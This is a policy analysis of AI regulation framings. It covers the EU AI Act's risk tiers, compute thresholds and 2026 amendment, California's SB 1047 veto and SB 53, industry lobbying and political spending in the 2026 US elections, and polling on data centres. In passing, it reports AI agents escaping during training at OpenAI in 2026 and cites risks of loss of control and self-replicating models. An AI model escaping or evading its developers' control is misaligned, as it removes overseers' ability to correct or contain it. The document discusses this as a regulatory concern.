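| Limited | A chatbot | Users must know that they are dealing with a machine |
| Minimal | A spam filter | No new duties |

The high-risk level copies the way the EU regulates toys, machinery and medical devices. A manufacturer must show that a product meets the legal requirements before selling it, usually by following agreed technical standards. For some products, it must also pay an independent inspection company, known as a notified body, to check the product. It can then sell the product in every member state.

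The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal gives the smooth functioning of the single market as the primary objective. Some governments were considering their own AI rules, which could have left companies facing different rules in each country. The proposal's legal basis was Article 114 of the EU treaty, which lets the Union harmonise national rules to support that market. The Union can legislate only where the treaties give it power, and Article 114 is one of its broadest powers. Anyone drafting an EU law on AI therefore had a strong reason to describe AI as a product, whatever they thought the danger was.

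### Models with no single use

Officials have to know what a system is for before they can place it in a tier. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, since it can write a poem, sort job applications or draft computer code. Slovenia, which chaired the member governments' negotiations in late 2021, wanted to leave such systems out of the Act. In the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), it proposed treating them as having no intended purpose, and said that selling or using one should not trigger any of the Act's requirements.

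This fit the original framing. If risk comes from use, the company that turns a model into a hiring tool creates the risk and should answer for it. But that company may know little about the model's training data, and it can't retrain the model. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*, France had changed course by May 2022, when it chaired the talks.

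The governments agreed on their position in December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT's release. As Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022) explains, the Commission would study the effects and decide later how the high-risk rules should apply to general-purpose systems. The European Parliament, whose consent the governments needed, then focused instead on "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build products. A 2023 comparison by the Council of the European Union sets Parliament's article on these models beside the governments' article on general-purpose "systems".

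The governments had taken up the problem of these models a year before ChatGPT's release, so the rules on them did not originate with the extinction warnings of 2023. The warnings may still have influenced the details. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, list loss of control and models that copy themselves among the risks of the most capable models.

The final law gives every provider of a general-purpose model some duties, chiefly to document the model and inform companies that build on it. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, as reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, regulators presume a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point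 operations (basic arithmetic calculations).

A common rule of thumb estimates the computation needed to train a language model as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters) and D is the number of word fragments (tokens) in its training data. The estimate does not depend on how people will use the model. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

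Developers can count computation before they release a model, but some of its abilities may become apparent only when people use it. Legislators gave this reasoning in a recital, reproduced by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, and called computation one of the relevant approximations of capability.

The approximation becomes less accurate over time in two ways. The category is for the most advanced models, but the threshold is fixed, so as the leading models improve, the category includes models that are far behind them. Better training methods also let developers reach a given capability with less computation. If the computation required halved every year, then after two years a developer could match a model trained at the threshold with a quarter of the computation and avoid the presumption. The Commission can change the threshold and designate models that fall below it. In Verfassungsblog's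 *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo doubts that anyone outside a few leading laboratories can confidently tell which side of the threshold a model is on.

### Two framings in one law

Legislators mostly added a second framing and left the first as it was. Suppose an employer uses a CV-sorting tool that a software firm has built on a very large model. The model's developer has duties because of what the model can do, wherever people use it. The software firm has high-risk duties because the tool is for hiring, and it would have them even if the tool ran on a much simpler program. The Commission's AI Office supervises the models, while national authorities supervise most uses.

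In October 2026, the European Commission's public guide to the law, *AI Act*, still showed a pyramid with the four original risk levels, which do not include systemic risk.

The newer framing took one idea from the older one, that duties mostly begin when a company puts a product on the market, as they do for toys. This suits hiring software, but it is less suited to incidents like the one at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when agents escaped during training, before they were on sale.

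### Forms, codes and inspectors

Companies have to use the Act's classification even to argue that their systems are not high-risk. If a provider thinks its system is harmless even though it falls under a listed high-risk use, the provider must document its reasons before selling the system and register it in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, shortened the database entry but kept the duty to register.

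They also added a list of 22 codes that governments must use to tell the Commission which kinds of AI each inspection company may assess. The last code is for emerging technologies that fit nowhere else and lists AI agents as an example, so the scheme covers agents whether or not it suits them.

The amendment also responded to apps that make fake nude pictures of real people by adding them, along with AI-made child sexual abuse material, to the existing tier of banned practices. Legislators had to adjust the original framing to do this. The ban covers systems whose purpose is to make such pictures, but also systems for which they are a foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider has not taken adequate precautions. A general image generator could fall under that second test even if it has no such purpose.

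These are documented channels for interpretive feedback, since officials used the existing categories to decide how to handle something new. The categories' effect is less certain, because Parliament and the governments would probably have outlawed such apps under another law if the AI Act had contained no list of bans.

The Act also creates material interests. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write the technical standards, inspection companies stand to earn fees, and the AI Office has staff and a growing mandate. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) compares the Office's new powers to those of competition regulators. The Office can carry out inspections and impose penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply.

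Inspection companies have already lobbied for the system they depend on. In Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), Hanane Taidi of TIC Council, their trade association, complained that many governments had missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing supervisory authorities. Without these authorities, no inspection company could get official approval under the Act. Such lobbying is what material feedback would look like at an early stage, but legislators still chose to delay, so the companies have not shown much power.

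Compliance spending has so far done less to sustain the framing. A company that has paid for lawyers, records and inspections may prefer the rules it knows to new ones. But most of the high-risk duties have yet to begin, so companies can still save money by having them postponed or reduced. Businesses did adapt to the Act's vocabulary early. BusinessEurope (2022), the employers' federation, said in a statement on the governments' draft that it was "gravely troubled" by the direction of the Act as a whole. Yet it praised the governments' work on classifying high-risk systems and was already bargaining over which systems belonged in that tier.

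### What "safety" means in three capitals

If official vocabulary matters this much, it should differ between governments that regulate AI differently. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, January 2026) compares policy texts that the EU, the United States and China published between 2023 and 2025, including the AI Act, President Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

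A program moved a window of 15 words through the texts and linked terms that appeared in it together. Guo and Zhang measured the strength of each link by normalised pointwise mutual information, whose standard formula is:

NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. The result is 0 if two terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if neither appears without the other. They also looked for the terms with the best-connected neighbours, which they took as a sign of how each government puts its policy into practice.

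| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms closest to "safety" | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Stability (0.24), testing (0.23) |
| Terms with the best-connected neighbours | Conformity assessment, notified body | Education, employment | Generated content, labelling |
| What the government regulates, on their reading | A product to certify | A system to make reliable | Infrastructure to keep stable |

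The Chinese term *anquan* means both safety and security. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things, and that they may therefore agree on very little when they agree on "AI safety" internationally.

They acknowledge that policy texts don't show how officials enforce the rules, and that the study covers only three powers over a short period. The word counts raise a more serious doubt, because the window moves one word at a time, so a single mention of a word falls into 15 windows. In the American texts, "robustness" and "reliability" each fall into exactly 15 windows, so the finding that American officials think of safety as an engineering quality seems to rest on one mention of each word.

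The European result is based on far more data, with 975 windows for "health". But drafters of EU law constantly repeat the formula "health, safety and fundamental rights", which would produce much of the association by itself. A detailed statute will also mention inspection bodies more often than an executive order or a diplomatic initiative, whatever the government's outlook.

Guo and Zhang trace the differences to legal and administrative habits that are older than AI policy. If they are right, this weakens the case for feedback. The product framing may have both arisen and lasted because EU officials regulate many things this way and Article 114 encourages them to.

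### The delay of 2026

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them as part of a "Digital Omnibus", a package to simplify EU technology law. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said companies needed standards and guidelines first and denied that the Commission was backing down. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that American and European technology companies had lobbied for looser rules and that Washington had raised concerns.

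The European consumer organisation BEUC called the proposal deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". Another group quoted by Euronews (2025) thought the proposal did not go far enough and wanted a higher computation threshold for systemic risk. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* argued that the Commission should have finished the standards and guidance instead of reopening a law whose main safeguards had not begun to apply.

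Parliament backed the idea in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports the final vote in June as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026) describes a hurried process, driven by companies' and governments' worries that they were not ready. The amendment came into force on 27 July, six days before the rules would have applied.

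| Part of the Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | Nine by the Commission's count, eight in force since February 2025 and the ninth, on sexual images, since 2 December 2026 |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | Rules apply from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices and toys | Rules apply from 2 August 2028, a year late |
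| Limited risk | Chatbot and deepfake disclosure in force since August 2026; image and text generators already on sale had until 2 December to mark their output |
| Minimal risk | Still no tier-specific duties |
| General-purpose models | Duties and the 10²⁵ threshold unchanged |

The high-risk tier has also shrunk. Legislators narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts unless its failure would endanger people. Machinery, one of the Commission's original examples of how AI rules would fit into product law, will now get its AI requirements from its own regulation. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 can stay on sale without meeting the high-risk rules until its provider significantly changes the design. Tools meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

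This is partly self-undermining feedback. The Act depended on standards, inspectors and national authorities that did not yet exist, and legislators wrote in the amendment that the delays had made compliance a heavier burden than they had expected. But *Governing AI Decision-Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) found that the EU, the United States and China had all softened their approach to AI since 2024, although the EU described the problem as a lack of public trust, the United States as a shortage of innovation and China as a threat to stability. A change common to all three probably has causes outside the AI Act, such as competition for investment. In February 2025, the Commission announced a plan to raise 200 billion euros for AI.

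The tiers survived this pressure. Companies, campaigners and governments argued over dates, definitions and one number, but few proposed classifying AI in another way. That looks like menu contraction, the narrowing of debate to adjustments of the existing approach. It could also be ordinary caution, since the Act took three years to negotiate and nobody had yet seen its main part in operation. The tiers assumed that every AI system has a particular use, which is no longer true. But the original reason for them still holds, because employers and banks still use AI to make decisions about people.

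### Rights as technical questions

Some critics object to classifying AI systems by risk at all. A manufacturer can reduce a risk to an acceptable level, but there is usually no acceptable level of rights violations. An employer can't defend discrimination against one applicant by pointing out that it is rare. Under the Act, addressing discrimination by hiring software becomes a matter of deciding which data to test, how to measure bias and how much of it to tolerate. Engineers and standards committees will make most of those decisions without the applicant's involvement.

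Inspection and paperwork are central to Guo and Zhang's European texts, which fits this criticism. The Good Lobby, a group that promotes citizens' participation in lawmaking, adds that the people most affected by AI may be least able to challenge it if only well-resourced organisations can find their way through the system. Even the Act's direct check on rights relies on paperwork. Some organisations that use high-risk systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights, and the AI Office must draw up a questionnaire template for them, including through an automated tool. The 2026 amendment kept the questionnaire and lets organisations reuse parts of an assessment they have already done for data protection.

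Defenders of the Act can reply that a right is of little use to people who can't find out what happened to them. A rejected applicant seldom knows why the software ranked them low, which the Commission gives as a reason for the Act. The technical requirements produce the records that an equality body or a court would need. The applicant can still sue, because the Act leaves discrimination law in place, and public bodies that protect rights can obtain the records through the authority that supervises the market. Finding out whether a program disadvantages women requires comparing its results for women and men, which is a technical task however one describes the right. The Act also bans a few practices outright.

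Raposo accepts the aim of protecting rights but doubts that such complicated rules achieve it, because uncertainty favours whoever has the most lawyers, money and time. Raposo wants more room for innovation, but makes nearly the same complaint about complexity as The Good Lobby, which wants more access for citizens.

The defence based on records is good if the records exist. The Act does not require companies to produce them for hiring and credit scoring before December 2027, and the provider of a tool already on sale by then may never have to.

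## California's safety bill and the organised interests around AI regulation

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill that also identified dangerous models by the computation used to train them, with a threshold ten times higher than the European Union's. Both houses of California's legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Many of its opponents presented regulation as a barrier to innovation. In this barrier framing, the problem is lost progress, and the cause is officials who make rules too early or in too many places. The judgement is that the lost benefits outweigh the harms prevented, and the remedy is few rules, preferably a single federal set.

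Of all the framings of AI, this one can most obviously sustain itself through money, because companies that grow under light regulation have more to spend on keeping it light. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes a race between policymakers and an industry that is becoming an interest group. Officials can't tell which rules a new technology needs until many people use it, but by then the industry may be strong enough to block those rules. Its strength depends on its money, the public's sympathy, and the number and location of the votes it can deliver.

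Callander adds that the first companies to enter a market are also the first to enter politics. They can lobby for standards that suit their own technical approach. This gives newcomers a reason to copy that approach, which makes the technology itself path dependent. The argument is theoretical and includes no data on AI. Its main example is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

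### What SB 1047 required

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed the bill as it stood that June. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over 100 million dollars. The leading models at the time had used about a tenth of that computation, so the bill would not at first have covered any model on the market.

Before training such a model, a developer would have to write a safety protocol, guard against theft and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that killed many people or did $500 million in damage. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. From 2028, outside auditors would have to certify compliance. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would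 oversee the system. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to 10 per cent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for later ones.

Modified copies were a harder problem. Anyone who obtains a published model can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further to change its behaviour. Under the bill, the original developer stayed responsible for the altered copy unless whoever fine-tuned it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Yet OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 examples. The committee put that at roughly 200,000 word fragments, compared with a leaked figure of 13 trillion for the original training of GPT-4, or one part in 65 million. A stranger could therefore remove the safeguards with very little training, and the developer would be responsible for the result. The committee doubted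 that any developer could guarantee safety on those terms. A company that publishes its models, as Meta did, could reasonably object to this whatever it thought about innovation in general.

### The two coalitions

The committee listed 39 organisations in favour of the bill, 19 against and four that wanted amendments. One of the three sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 extinction statement. Many of the other supporters were small AI safety groups and start-ups, though the state's service workers' union also supported the bill.

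Most of the opponents were trade associations. Some, such as TechNet, represented technology companies, but others represented fuel retailers, land title companies and, in the case of the Flasher Barricade Association, suppliers of roadwork barriers. Businesses in these other groups were unlikely to train a model costing 100 million dollars. The California Chamber of Commerce wrote on behalf of a coalition, so the AI companies could draw on an organisation that older industries had built. A new industry may therefore gain political influence at a smaller size than Callander supposes.

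The Chamber complained that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk uses and would make developers liable for misuse they could not foresee. Another trade group, the Chamber of Progress, argued that the bill would entrench the largest companies. According to ThePrint, Google and Meta also sent letters of concern, and Meta said the bill could make California unfavourable to AI development. OpenAI (2024) warned that engineers would leave the state, asked for federal rules instead of a "patchwork of state laws", and briefly mentioned competition from China.

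Lawmakers supplied some of these arguments. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that companies might leave California or withhold their models. OpenAI quoted this warning two weeks later, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited the same letter when it wrote to Newsom. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the Assembly's speaker that substantial problems remained even after amendments. OpenAI and the business groups documented their use of Lofgren's letter, but they would presumably have opposed the bill anyway. Quotation alone does not meet Pierson's standard, because it need not have changed anyone's behaviour.

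On the other side, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation". Other supporters borrowed their opponents' vocabulary. In a California State Senate press release, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm said that SB 1047 "would drive both safety and innovation". Calvin may well have been right, but advocates who defend a safety law this way accept innovation as a standard for judging it.

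The clearest evidence of a company changing the text of SB 1047 concerns Anthropic, which shared the bill's aims and got more out of the process than most. It had offered to support the bill if legislators changed it, and in August they adopted many of its suggestions. They dropped the planned Frontier Model Division and cut back the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Anthropic (2024) then told Newsom that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain. The company was worried about self-undermining feedback: it reasoned that safety research was too young for detailed rules, and that burdensome ones could discredit later attempts to prevent catastrophe. It also had commercial reasons to care, and described the final burden as feasible for "companies like ours".

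### The veto and the question of capture

The Assembly passed the final version by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to Kris Yotam's wiki, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Early in the veto message, Newsom (2024) noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His main objection was that the bill used a model's size to measure its danger. Small specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law aimed at large ones could give the public a "false sense of security". It would also apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. Newsom wanted rules that considered whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, much as the European Commission had first proposed and the California Chamber had demanded. He used the barrier framing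 more briefly, when he warned about curtailing innovation. He also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe.

The objection to size is fairly easy to answer, because a threshold that misses dangerous small models can still catch dangerous large ones, and legislators could have dealt with the small ones separately. CalChamber (2024), the state Chamber's advocacy service, nevertheless thanked Newsom and said the bill "would have stifled AI innovation", giving that innovation framing more prominence than Newsom had.

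Critics of the industry often describe outcomes like this as regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term for policies that go against the public interest and that industry brought about through some identifiable mechanism. This excludes policies that please companies but that they had no part in, and good policies that result from lobbying.

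Wei and colleagues listed 15 mechanisms of industry influence on policy and interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society about which ones AI companies use in the United States. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others, or spread stories about regulation doing harm. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of the information that officials receive. According to a count that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 per cent between 2022 and 2023, and industry organisations had hired 85 per cent of them.

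The interviews record what informed experts outside the companies believe, and the number who mention a mechanism doesn't measure its strength. The definition is still useful for judging the veto, because both of its conditions are in dispute. People who thought SB 1047 was badly drafted will deny that the veto harmed the public. The mechanism is also disputable, because Newsom had reason to protect 32 leading companies, with their jobs and taxes, even if none of them had hired a lobbyist. The state's dependence on these companies is a kind of material feedback, although we can't tell from the veto message how much it mattered.

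The AI Now Institute sees the fight over California's bill as a turning point. In its account, companies that had spent 2023 calling themselves pro-regulation resisted the first narrow rule that might bind them, which opened the way for a general campaign that set regulation against innovation. It notes that within fifteen months Sam Altman went from telling Congress that regulation was essential to lobbying against a minor safety provision. OpenAI would reply that it had always wanted federal rules. The framing of regulation as a barrier to innovation was also older than this fight, since Britain had subtitled its 2023 white paper "A pro-innovation approach", but the fight may have given it a large and visible victory.

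### A milder law and the attempt to override it

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. According to the California Legislature's (2025) summary before the final vote, the bill requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose other specified information. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 37 votes to none, and the Assembly passed the bill by 45 to 7. Newsom signed it in September. Unlike SB 1047, it does not require audits or a shutdown capability, and it does not ban the release of unreasonably risky models.

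Newsom had objected to SB 1047 because it regulated models by size, but the law he signed a year later also does this, and it keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The lighter burden on companies probably mattered more to him than his veto message implied. He could also cite the experts he had convened after the veto, who recommended greater transparency. The change looks like menu contraction, because requirements to disclose risks replaced requirements to prevent harm. However, the law also created a legal duty where companies had previously made only voluntary promises.

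New York followed in December with the RAISE Act. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* describes the two laws as largely similar, since both require companies to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and impose civil penalties on those that don't. It also describes them as together starting to work as a national standard. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the number of the year before, and enacted almost 150, so any attempt to discourage them with the barrier framing had little success.

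Its supporters in Washington tried directly to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for federal legislation, again asking Congress to override state rules it considered too burdensome.

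By then, some of the conditions that had supported the argument against a patchwork of state laws were gone. In August 2024 OpenAI could point to President Biden's executive order and the federal AI Safety Institute as the beginnings of a national system, and Newsom also mentioned the institute in his veto message. Trump's administration had since revoked the order and renamed the institute, but opponents of state laws kept asking for federal rules. Several of them were the same people as before, so repetition by sponsors explains the argument's persistence better than feedback does.

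The public showed little enthusiasm for barring states from regulating AI. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported that 16 per cent of 1,007 likely voters supported a bar. Half would let states regulate until Congress acted, and another 20 per cent would let them set their own rules indefinitely. When asked to choose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, 78 per cent chose standards and 8 per cent chose no regulation. The institute argues for oversight, and its question described the standards as protection against bioweapons and loss of control, which few people would oppose. The question about state laws was worded more neutrally, and even among Republicans only 20 per cent wanted to bar them.

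### What remains without the sponsors

Opinions recorded before the industry organised suggest how the framing would fare by itself. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, to which 129 offices in 44 states replied. Asked to choose between two views, 73 per cent said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern that innovators should take more seriously, while the others said that the benefits for innovation were tremendous and the risks fairly easy to handle. Republicans were somewhat more likely than Democrats to say that regulation would "stifle innovation", but a gap of that size would appear by chance about one time in eleven.

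The parties differed more over methods. Among Democrats, 67 per cent favoured formal government regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans, and Republicans gave much more weight to the views of private companies. The barrier framing therefore had a receptive audience before any AI committee spent money. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because the response rate was about 2 per cent and no one from California replied.

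Jacobson and colleagues also followed AI bills through three state legislatures to see what made the bills partisan. They identified four triggers: how supporters define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy area the bill falls into. In Colorado in 2021, ten insurance associations opposed a bill on discriminatory pricing, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and legislators voted along party lines. A year later, six academics supported limits on facial recognition there, only two witnesses opposed the limits, and some Republicans voted in favour.

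Businesses sometimes supported more rules. In Idaho in 2019, a trade group for bail insurers helped write a law that opened courts' risk-assessment software to public inspection. The software threatened its members' business because courts could use it to release defendants without bail. Republicans, who dominated the legislature, passed the law unanimously. Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law, so they can't say how often organised opposition defeated a bill. But their cases suggest that an industry calls regulation a barrier when the rules would cost it money, and describes it differently when they would hurt a competitor.

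The best evidence on the wider public comes from a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between hypothetical proposals. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each proposal aimed at innovation or safety, relied on government or companies, and applied nationally or internationally. These features varied randomly and independently, so the researchers could isolate each feature's effect.

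Respondents preferred proposals aimed at safety to those aimed at innovation by 12 percentage points, which implies a split of about 56 to 44 per cent. This gap was roughly four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. The gap in the United States was among the widest, while India's was smaller and China's was not statistically significant. Left-right ideology made no difference. Respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs still preferred safety, but less strongly. Legislators and their advisers mostly belong to that group, so some would probably find the barrier framing persuasive even if nobody lobbied them.

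Both surveys made people choose between safety and innovation. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports a Gallup question that did the same, in which 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Respondents who think, like Calvin, that good rules could help with both could not say so. Most respondents to such questions reject the framing's judgement, but the questions repeat its premise that more safety means less progress. That premise could last a long time without a lobby, while the demand to override state laws, with 16 per cent support, looks far more dependent on its sponsors.

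### Two networks of committees

In the second half of 2025, after the moratorium's defeat, investors and executives set up Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, which raise money to influence elections. The network promised to support candidates who favoured a consistent national framework for AI (Leading the Future, 2025). Meta started a separate committee to oppose state regulation. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded Public First to back candidates who wanted stricter rules.

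The figures below come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, which reviewed federal filings; Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*; and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The figure for Public First's spending is the group's own count.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
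|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei; other donors concerned with AI safety |
| Raised | Over 125 million dollars in 2025 | 80 million dollars reported before the election, half from Anthropic |
| Spent on the 2026 elections | At least 54 million dollars | More than 63 million dollars |
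| Spent on the Bores race | 8 million dollars against him | 15 million dollars for him |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

Public First's donors are an organised interest too. Anthropic sells the same kind of product as OpenAI, and rules that apply to every large developer would stop rivals from saving money on safety. Economists have long warned that established companies may welcome regulation because it keeps newcomers out. That concern applies only weakly to SB 1047, because its $100 million threshold would have spared most newcomers. Still, NDTV Profit describes both networks as unabashed promoters of AI, and voters who wanted less AI had no committee of comparable size.

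OpenAI and Anthropic both grew rich under light regulation, and people at the two companies used the proceeds to fight each other politically. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the material-feedback argument. Callander had hoped that policymakers might split the industry in this way, so that companies would compete in politics as well as in the market, but the split happened without policymakers' help.

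### The Bores race and what the money bought

Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act, was running for Congress in Manhattan. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* reports that Leading the Future's first ad against him claimed he would empower "dysfunctional bureaucrats", "crush innovation" and cost New York jobs. The ad also said, inaccurately, that groups funded by the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried were backing him. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month.

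Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026, although Public First had spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him. The attack may have worked, or voters may have preferred another candidate for reasons unrelated to AI. One race isn't enough to tell which, and the ads combined the barrier framing with so many other charges that its effect can't be judged from the result.

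Leading the Future didn't always use the framing in public. An ad for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, called him a "Trump conservative" and praised technology investment as a way to defeat China, but never mentioned AI. If the committee had been confident that voters disliked AI regulation, it would presumably have told them that Gober opposed it.

Its success rate of 41 in 48 is also less impressive than it looks, because many of its candidates were running in safe seats. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, it concentrated on primaries, where it thought money would do more to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI. It spent $27.4 million on them, including the campaign against Bores. In November, one of its committees and a closely linked one spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from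 South Carolina, who lost in a state Trump had carried by 18 points. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* describes a broader revolt against technology companies, driven partly by anger over data centres. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

If the money bought more than repetition, the candidates who received it should have moved towards the donors' position, but the best-documented examples suggest otherwise. Leading the Future spent over 2 million dollars on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and backed state AI rules that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said that AI "could also destroy our kids". Jimmy Panetta of California spoke of preserving "American innovation and competitiveness" after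 nearly 600,000 dollars of support, but the committee may have chosen him because he already held that view. A proper test would compare the votes of funded members with those of similar unfunded members, but the new Congress has not yet cast any votes.

The campaign against Bores also produced self-undermining feedback within a few months, as its sponsors lost support inside the industry. The campaign mobilised advocates of AI safety, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of 25 million dollars after OpenAI employees protested. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said in October that he would not give again.

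Money may have a greater effect on what Congress doesn't do. Legislators who saw what happened to Bores may decide not to introduce a bill, and that decision would leave no record. A determined group can also block a federal law more easily than its opponents can pass one. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A federal law to override the states would ordinarily need them too. The new House will also include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the architects of the California and Colorado laws that it would override.

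## Data centres: a framing that began with local costs

OpenAI and Anthropic could back rival candidates for Congress, but on 3 November 2026 both were on the losing side of almost every local vote about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Experts and executives had promoted the race and extinction framings from early on, whereas the case against data centres came largely from people who lived near existing or proposed sites.

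In this local-costs framing, the problem is higher electricity bills, scarce water, noise and lost farmland. The cause is a company that wants the land and officials who let it build. The judgement is that residents are made worse off so that others can profit, and the remedy is to restrict the building or make the company cover the costs it imposes. This is a branch of the present-harms framing, but people can hold it without an opinion about AI, because a data centre that only stored photographs could cause the same problems.

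Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the movement to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups challenged an xAI facility over its pollution and the lack of public oversight. The November 2025 elections in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia gave the first sign that the issue might sway voters, although Fortune (2025) cautioned that no exit poll had asked about it.

### A year of polling

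At the end of 2025 many Americans had no firm view on data centres. *Views of AI and data centers* (Cousens, Smith and Russell, 2025) reports a December survey of 1,000 registered voters by Navigator Research, a Democratic-aligned pollster. In that survey, 36 per cent would support a data centre in their local community, 32 per cent would oppose it and 32 per cent were unsure. Most had heard little or nothing about new data centres being built. When Navigator asked again nine months later, 58 per cent were opposed, according to *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026).

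Three other pollsters also repeated their own questions: Emerson College Polling (*Opposition to data centers growing*), the Annenberg Public Policy Center (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026) and Heatmap Pro (reported in *Local Data Centers Face Opposition, New Surveys Show*, 2026).

| Pollster | What it asked about | Opposed at first | Opposed later |
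|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator | A data centre in the respondent's local community | 32% (December 2025) | 58% (September 2026) |
| Emerson | Data centres in or near the respondent's community | 42% (December 2025) | 63% (July 2026) |
| Annenberg | "the construction of new data centers in your area" | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |
| Heatmap Pro | A data centre near the respondent's community | 42% (August 2025) | 75% (August 2026) |

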